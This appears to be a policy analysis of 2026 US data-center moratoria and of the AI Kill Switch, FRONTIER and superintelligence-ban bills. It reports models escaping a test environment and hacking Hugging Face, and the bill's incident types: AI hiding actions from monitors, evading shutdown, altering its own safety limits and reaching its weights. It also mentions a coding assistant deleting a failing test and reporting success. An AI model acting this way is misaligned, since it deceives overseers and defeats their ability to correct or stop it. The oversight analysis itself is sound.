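Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), last updated on 21 April, listed no later action, no floor debate and no cosponsors, even among the committee's 13 Democrats. The only organization it listed as lobbying on the bill was an association of mechanical contractors, which suggests that the large technology companies did not consider the bill much of a threat.

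### What existing sites could still train

Many of the existing data centers, which the bill would leave running, are already large enough to train a frontier model. Suppose that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in earlier examples, and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Then

time = operations × power per chip ÷ (site power × operations per second per chip)

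For a run of 10^25 operations at a 20-megawatt site, this gives

10^25 × 1,400 ÷ (2 × 10^7 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.75 × 10^6 seconds

or about 20 days. A site of 946 megawatts, which is typical of the very largest, would need about 10 hours.

| Existing site | Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | About 14,300 | 20 days | 203 days |
| 946 megawatts | About 676,000 | 10 hours | 4 days |

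In a hundred days the larger site could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, 23 times the 10^26 threshold in Hawley's and Romney's bills. These estimates are rough. The real run would probably take longer because it is hard to make 676,000 chips work efficiently on one model, though newer chips that perform more operations per watt would shorten it. Even at half the assumed speed, the site would perform 10^25 operations in less than a day.

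Much would depend on the word "upgrading", which the bill does not define. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is probably a repair, but replacing every chip with a newer model looks like an upgrade, since the definition of a data center includes its equipment and server racks. If the courts agreed, each site would be limited to its existing hardware, but researchers could keep improving their algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate MIRI's treaty drafters describe, then after two years a training run at the same site would be as useful as one nine times larger today.

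The bill would still slow AI development somewhat. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers, so without new sites, a bigger training run would leave fewer chips for paying users. Unlike a moratorium on training alone, the bill would also reduce the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter warned about. Companies could not install large numbers of new chips during the halt, so they would have less unused capacity for one very large training run when it ended.

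A moratorium would be unfair to companies that had not finished building. A laboratory with a 946-megawatt site could keep training there, while a competitor with a half-built site could not. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a milder version of this effect after the November local votes. It advises investors that existing data centers are becoming more valuable, because limits on new ones protect them from competition and may let their owners charge higher rents.

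### Maine and the paper mill in Jay

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium, with support from both parties. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local governments from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Maine Lawmakers Fail to Override Mills' Data Center Ban Veto*. A new state council would have studied the effects of data centers during those 18 months.

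Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April. She agreed that a moratorium was "appropriate", and would have signed this one if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The mill accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. Mills expected the data center to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

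Legislators had already rejected an exemption for Jay by a wide margin, according to IT Brew's *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the required two-thirds.

Mills cited letters of support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) describes emails in which the developer sought local letters to help her justify a veto. This makes the letters weaker evidence than Mills suggested, but the support was not necessarily fake, because Jay's elected Select Board had voted for the project.

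The developer, Tony McDonald, said the site would use no more than 82 megawatts. The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, doubted this and told IT Brew that McDonald had given her a figure of 150 to 225 megawatts in February. McDonald replied that the higher figure was the amount the utility could supply without upgrading the grid.

Both were arguing about the grid. Exempting one site with an existing power connection would have been a fairly small concession in a bill meant to protect electricity customers. It would have been a much larger one in a bill meant to limit what AI companies can train, because at the rates in the worked example, 82 megawatts is enough for 10^25 operations in about five days.

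On the day of the veto, Mills signed another bill, which excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives. She later set up a study council by executive order.

### New York's two moratoria

On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop the state for one year from issuing permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The bill would also permanently require large data centers to pay separate electricity and water rates, buy a rising share of renewable power and invest in the places where they are built (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

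Assembly member Josh Jensen, a Republican, objected that by passing even a 12-month halt, the state would tell companies to "build that future someplace else", according to WXXI News' *Legislature OKs moratorium on new, large data centers* (2026). Some companies probably would build elsewhere, which would help New Yorkers worried about their electricity bills, at least if the other state is on a separate grid. It would not help people worried about AI itself, because a model trained in Ohio is just as dangerous to New Yorkers as one trained in New York.

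Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" in May, but on 14 July she imposed a moratorium by executive order and made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that she was responding partly to the size of the projects in 30 pending applications. Her order also lasts a year, but it covers only data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts. A company could still build a 49-megawatt site, which could complete 10^25 operations in a little over eight days.

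New York's order was the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers, since Maine's bill never took effect (CBS News, *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). It was also the only statewide halt in this group in force by late November.

| Measure | Smallest site covered | Length | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | 20 megawatts | Until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
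| New York legislature's bill | 20 megawatts | One year | Waiting for the governor's decision |
| Hochul's executive order | 50 megawatts | One year | In force since July |

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it preferred Hochul's approach to the legislature's. Hochul had handled the RAISE Act similarly, replacing the legislature's ban on releasing unsafe models with milder rules that companies found easier to accept. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (WXXI News, 23 November 2026) reported that she had not yet signed or vetoed the legislature's moratorium and had until the end of the year to do so.

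Governor Kathy Hochul's order makes a veto easier to defend, because she can say that New York already has a pause. But the order would not replace the bill's permanent rules on rates, renewable power and community investment. She could instead sign the bill after negotiating changes with legislative leaders, as she did with the RAISE Act.

At least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium by late October. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a bill to regulate data centers, and one of his deputies later urged Congress to adopt similar rules (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*).

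Towns have moved faster than states. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March 2026. In June, the town board of East Fishkill, New York, passed a three-year moratorium after residents learned of a proposed data center that would use 1,000 megawatts of power. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) quotes a local farmer whose aquifer had already run dry in some years and who worried about a nearby creek and his electricity bill.

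### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports for the election reference site Ballotpedia that voters favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

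Other counts differ. Soon after the vote, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that at least 33 places had voted to keep data centers out. It cited *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44 restrictions and one vote in favor of data centers, crediting "Rosebud Consulting", apparently the same firm.

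The tracker classifies each result by its effect, so a "no" to a proposed data center counts as a restriction. News reports are therefore inaccurate when they describe all the restrictive results as measures that voters "approved". The most reliable figure is 40 restrictive results out of 41, because Bonatesta breaks it down by type and National Law Review gives the same total after all the votes were counted. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) also counts 41 measures and calls them the largest wave of such votes on record.

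The 40 results vary a lot in strength:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers approved | 5 |
| Partial ban approved, for example on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium approved | 3 |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantee rules approved | 5 |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition approved | 2 |
| Rezoning or another step toward a data center defeated | 6 |
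| Nonbinding statement of support defeated | 7 |

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) said that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. That overstates the results, because only 20 of the 40 measures were bans or moratoria and nine had no legal force. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters supported restrictions, but every Illinois measure in Bonatesta's breakdown was nonbinding.

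All three moratoria were in Maine, where Governor Janet Mills had vetoed a statewide moratorium in April. Some limits elsewhere will last much longer. The New Republic reported that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it.

These votes show strong opposition in the places that held them, but those were not typical American towns. Residents usually organize a ballot measure because a company wants to build nearby, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Still, opponents of the data centers won against much better-funded campaigns. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, told Mother Jones that companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but nobody seems to dispute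 that the companies' side had more money.

The opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters chose to require voter approval for large tax districts, a common way to subsidize development, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide three more measures in December.

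Even binding measures may not stop projects that already have approval, since many states protect a developer's existing rights. A company that one town turns away can apply in another. Forty local votes could make construction slower and more expensive without much reducing the total computing power available for AI.

### Electricity, water or AI risk?

The legal texts are the best evidence of what people wanted to prevent. The most common kind of measure in November limited a site's electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. None of the state and local measures described here depends on what a data center's computers do, so they would treat a site that trains frontier models the same as one that stores photographs.

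The campaigns had similar priorities. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors. Maine Conservation Voters' *Governor Mills Vetoes Bill to Pause Large Scale AI Data Center Development* (2026) says supporters of LD 307 wanted to protect consumers from higher costs and limit pollution and water use. In Common Dreams' *Maine Gov. Mills Ripped for Veto of Landmark AI Data Center Moratorium*, Food & Water Watch, which has backed similar proposals in several states, complained of electricity rates, false promises of jobs and the industrialization of small towns.

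Hochul gave similar reasons when she signed her order, saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", a depleted water supply or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). In Ohio, where about half of November's votes took place, a university poll in October found that 55 percent of adults opposed data centers in their communities. The poll's director told FOX 2 Detroit that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas were worried about electric bills and the grid.

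Some evidence suggests that concern about AI itself also played a part. McDonald, the developer in Jay, said of his opponents that "part of their fear is fear of AI", according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026). He had reason to blame fear of AI rather than his project, but he had also spent months talking to the people involved. In WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), the reporter Jon Campbell saw the New York moratorium as part of Hochul's wider effort to present herself as skeptical of AI, at a time when whistleblowers were speaking out and public concern was growing.

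People can also object to a data center for several reasons at once. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may find it easier to complain to the zoning board about noise, which the board can do something about. Dislike of AI therefore probably contributed more than the stated reasons suggest. But there is very little evidence that fear of AI escaping human control, as distinct from dislike of AI, decided any local vote. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash to utility costs, noise and other local effects, and "not just artificial intelligence in general".

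People who oppose data centers do not necessarily consider them the most important issue. Siena University found in August that New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one. But in an October Quinnipiac University poll reported by WXXI News, only 2 percent of likely voters in the state named AI data centers as the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22 percent who named the economy and 19 percent the cost of living. Those who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of their electricity bills.

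Blocking a data center prevents AI training there whatever the opponents' motives, as campaigners for a pause on AI could argue, but only while the opposition lasts. Companies can meet many of the local objections by generating their own power, recycling their cooling water and compensating the neighbors. Hochul has suggested that developers pay $1 million per megawatt to the communities where they build. That would have added about 15 percent to the cost of the Jay project, which was to be 82 megawatts and cost $550 million. A company could make the payment, win the town's support and then train any AI system it liked. S. 4214 would prevent this by making federal approval of AI products a condition of building again, but the towns and states that voted in 2026 did not ask for that.

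## The 2026 bills for emergency shutdown and outside audits

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would let an official switch off an AI system that is already running, which none of the data center moratoria would do. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The break-in made both bills more urgent, but it does not explain most of their provisions. The sponsors' copy of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft.

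### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the shorter of the two bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It covers a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

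Heron, the hypothetical frontier model from earlier sections, would meet the first test at about $230 million. Whether it would meet the revenue test is less certain, because that depends on which sales count. If only Heron's own sales count, its developer could launch it in March 2027 and remain outside the law until January 2028, because Heron would have earned nothing the year before its launch. If sales of the company's earlier large models also count, the law could apply from the first day. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle this by rule, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

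The Secretary would also have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says companies would also have to be able to "throttle" their systems. The bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating this, along with other partial measures such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

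Before ordering a company to act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could block the order. The Secretary would also have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A person or system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
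- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires that someone has been harmed, and the last two are very broad. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test and reports success has arguably hidden an action from a monitoring mechanism. The order would have to be "proportionate", which should protect a company from losing its whole product over a deleted test, but the Secretary would initially decide what is proportionate.

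The bill is weaker against people who misuse an AI. If a terrorist persuaded Heron to design a pathogen, the Secretary could act before anyone died only by arguing that Heron had pursued a goal its developer never intended. If the developer's own tests had shown before release that Heron would give such help, the Secretary could do nothing, because incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. This exception is sensible because a company might test less if every alarming result could get its product shut down, but it also excludes much of the evidence that would arrive in time to prevent harm.

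The exception may even put the Hugging Face break-in outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) noted that the incident began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it applies only if the company offers the system to others. The sponsors could solve both problems by ending the exception once a system reaches computers outside the test, and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

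### An order with no expiry date

An order under the Kill Switch Act would take effect at once and have no expiry date. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check compliance by audit or inspection, and would report the incident and the order to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

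These deadlines don't help a company that accepts the order, spends four months fixing the model and then wants to switch it back on. They suit only a company that thinks the order was wrong from the start. The bill contains no test for lifting an order and no procedure for asking the Secretary to lift one, so after day 60 the company would depend mainly on the Secretary's goodwill. Even the emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, which a critic called authoritarian, had time limits.

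The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. That is about two weeks' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but less than four hours' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. For the larger company, the Attorney General's power to seek a court order would matter more than the fine.

The actions listed in the bill all concern a model in operation, not training, so a company under an order could probably keep training its next model.

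### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The second bill began as part of a much larger one, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the larger bill on 4 June 2026 to get comments before introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered workers, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have overridden state rules for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed it within hours.

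Illinois's legislature had just passed SB 315, which required independent audits of large developers. The federal draft expanded that idea, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier AI part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

### Audits of the promise and of the company

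California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act hold a developer only to a safety framework that it writes itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps this arrangement but adds outside checks that grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a risk report by the day of release, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
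| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending in three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safety work were good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, would examine models in internal use as well as those on sale, and would report at least every six months. The company and the Department of Commerce would receive each report at the same time, so the company could not soften it first.

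"Good enough" has an unusual definition. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how large and how likely each is. Suppose that Heron would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so Heron would pass comfortably. Few regulators would approve a bridge on those terms. The estimate of a 1 percent chance would also be close to a guess, and an optimistic company and a worried verifier could both defend their own figure.

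A bad report would not by itself keep Heron off the market. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that was adequate. The bill does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations, although Commerce's regulations might. The verifier's main power is to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, which it would have to do within 72 hours if it found that Heron's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

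Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require Commerce to revoke the license of a verifier that approved a company whose models turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct. Losing a license would be a serious penalty for a firm with few other clients, but it would be mild compared with the harm the firm might have failed to prevent.

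### Commerce's power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The catastrophe would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It would also have to result from a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

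The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which is weaker than "imminent" sounds because the risk must be near even if the disaster is not. For example, a model that could plausibly help somebody build a weapon next year presents that risk today. This wording lets the Secretary act early, as the power is intended to allow, but it also gives courts little basis for restraining a Secretary who acts on thin evidence.

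The procedure restrains the Secretary more than the definition does. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Heron on 1 March. Normally the developer would get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest. To keep Heron suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before then. The final order would last 90 days, until about 14 July, and each renewal would need new findings.

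Before a final order, courts could review the case only on constitutional grounds, so Heron could be off the market for more than six weeks on one official's preliminary view. But the developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Each order would also have to list the conditions for ending it.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
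|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened outside testing | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| What it can stop | Operation and user access | Development, release and internal use |
| Length | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Court review | On a petition within 60 days | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
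| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison for willful violations |

Section 8 fits the Hugging Face case better because it would apply to an unreleased model used internally. The Secretary would still have to find that models able to break into one company posed a material risk of a far larger attack, but that finding does not seem difficult to make.

It could also stop training, but perhaps not until the run passes 10^26 operations. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that number, so a developer could argue that a model halfway there is not yet a frontier model. The drafters probably did not intend this, and changing a few words would fix it.

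The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the kind of informal pressure that the advocacy group ARI complained about in August. Lieu said the Commerce Department had already used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. An administration could still get around the limit by giving a different reason for restricting a model.

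The same clause conflicts with the Kill Switch Act. Under the clause, no other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security might be able to act against a misbehaving model only when the danger was not catastrophic. A court might apply the later law, but Congress would do better to put one department in charge.

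### Acting on a warning or stopping in advance

Both bills leave AI development alone until an official sees a reason to intervene. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill instead sets a pause in advance. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

An emergency order has to wait for an official to learn of the problem and decide to act, whereas a halt imposed in advance does not. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. In a hypothetical case, an escaped system that started with one computer and doubled the number it controlled every day would control 8 after three days and about 33,000 after 15. The 72-hour deadline is clearly better, and a 15-day deadline makes little sense in a bill about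 emergencies.

A halt based on training compute requires no evidence about any particular model, so it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. An emergency order affects only the model in question, but somebody has to recognize the danger and be willing to act on it. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration already had the power to ground the aircraft, but it did not do so until March 2019, three days after a second crash. The two crashes killed 346 people. The case doesn't clearly support advance approval either, since the same agency had certified the plane before it carried passengers.

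Officials will find it harder to shut down a model as more people depend on it. Switching off Heron in its first week would annoy its customers, but doing so after two years might disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies. The Kill Switch Act rightly directs the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure and backup systems. An advance halt avoids this disruption because it applies before anyone relies on the new model. A shutdown order to a developer also cannot stop copies that have been stolen or published.

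Emergency powers are easier to abuse than a general halt. A Secretary could threaten one company's main product over a minor incident while ignoring a worse one at a friendlier company, and the threat alone might make the company comply. A general halt treats competitors more equally, at least until someone has to decide which company may resume first. It also seems likely that emergency powers would go unused even when there is good reason to use them, because the Trump administration opposes heavy regulation of AI.

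A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an advance halt costs $300 billion in delayed benefits and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 1 percent chance of happening and cost $100 trillion. The expected loss without any law is $1 trillion. If emergency orders stop a share q of such catastrophes in time, the remaining expected loss is

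(1 − q) × $1 trillion

Leaving aside the cost of emergency orders, they are better than the halt if q is above 70 percent and worse if it is lower. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the halt is not worth its cost even if emergency orders never work. People who favor a halt usually think both that catastrophe is fairly likely and that a dangerous system will give little warning. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for emergency orders, because it was a warning that killed nobody, and some for a halt, because it became public only after the models had broken in.

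### Why opponents of a pause support a kill switch

On 8 October, Lieu and Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a kill switch but rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. A shutdown capability burdens a company little until something goes wrong, so a legislator can support it without accepting any delay to American AI. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, also backs Lieu's bill, so the bill's supporters disagree about how often a kill switch should be used.

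Neither bill seems to have come close to a vote. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu had been asking for quick passage since August, when he told CNBC that Congress needed to finish the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On 9 November he said members could pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. It is unclear whether the committee held a hearing or anyone tried a discharge petition, which lets 218 House members force a bill out of committee.

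The FRONTIER Act went to Guthrie's committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no later action in September. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the text, of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lieu was drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, so the Democrats might have two competing bills in January.

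Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Their prospects may then improve, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw openings for bipartisan bills but considered their scope and timing uncertain because Trump can still veto them.

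## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system with certain dangerous abilities, and pause the development of large models until a new federal department had written rules for them. The kill switch and audit bills would allow much of the work that this bill would prevent.

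Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar's House version is H.R. 10538. The sponsors had announced the bill on 3 September, when Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation", and they changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks before its introduction. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* mistakenly gives 3 September as the date of introduction.

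### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined superintelligence as a system that met either of two criteria. The first was having, or being easily modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second was being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the U.S. government.

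By 23 September both parts of the definition were narrower. According to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence is AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Leaving out "undermining" is an improvement, because a program that spread convincing lies about an election might undermine a government without being able to replace it.

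Leaving out "match" makes a bigger difference. Suppose examiners compare Heron, the hypothetical frontier model from earlier sections, with the best human specialists in 100 fields. Heron beats them in 30 fields, equals them in 40 and does worse in 30. Under the earlier wording, Heron is a superintelligence because it matches or exceeds the specialists in 70 fields, which a court would probably call a broad range. Under the later wording, it is not a superintelligence because it exceeds them in only 30.

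The change therefore separates superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors published their summary, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the first definition might have covered Astra.

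The later wording still doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed. If Heron were compared with ordinary adults instead of specialists, it might outperform them in 90 of the 100 fields and be illegal. Congress could settle this by naming the best specialists as the standard.

Casar has also described superintelligence more simply, as AI so powerful that people are unable "to control it or turn it off", in remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The first half of the bill's definition concerns ability rather than control, so the bill would ban a system that beat every specialist but reliably obeyed its operators, even though Casar's description would not cover it.

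Unlike the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the bill sets no conditions for lifting its ban, and someone who signed the statement could reasonably object to that. A developer that solved the control problem would have to ask Congress to change the law. This may not matter much in practice, since a Congress that believed the problem was solved could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote. But the sponsors missed a chance to tell researchers what they would need to show to get the ban lifted.

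### Three restrictions in one bill

The bill's ban on superintelligence would probably affect companies less at first than its other two restrictions. Its title emphasizes the ban, as does Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which says Sanders and Casar are "drawing a line in the sand on one type of AI".

| Restriction | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
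| Superintelligence ban | Systems that exceed people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Only by a later law |
| Precursor ban | Any system that shows one of six listed traits | For a single system, presumably once its developer has removed the trait |
| Pause | Development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | When the new department is running and has made its rules |

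Under a ban on superintelligence alone, the department would have to "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence that somebody built, but a system able to disempower humanity might also be able to stop officials from destroying it. Even if it could not, nobody would know for certain that a system was superintelligent until after its training, when the law had already failed to prevent it. A legislator who takes the danger seriously therefore has good reason to ban an earlier stage of development.

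The bill calls these earlier signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to a Reason article by Del Schlangen, it defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Casar said the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, and told reporters that it prohibits using AI to design nuclear weapons. MeriTalk reported that the bill would prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

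The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed trait, and "deploy" includes a company's internal use. The ban on possession would reach well beyond AI companies, to a university that keeps an open model of this kind on its servers or a hobbyist who has downloaded one. "Fund" could cover investors, and perhaps a customer who pays for such a system's development.

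The phrase "could lead to" is potentially broader than the six traits, because almost any useful improvement in AI, such as better memory or better programming, could be a step toward superintelligence. Judges usually read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it, so they would probably keep the ban close to the six traits. A criminal law should not depend on that interpretation, and the drafters could remove the doubt by stating that the list is complete.

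### Which models exceed 10^25 operations

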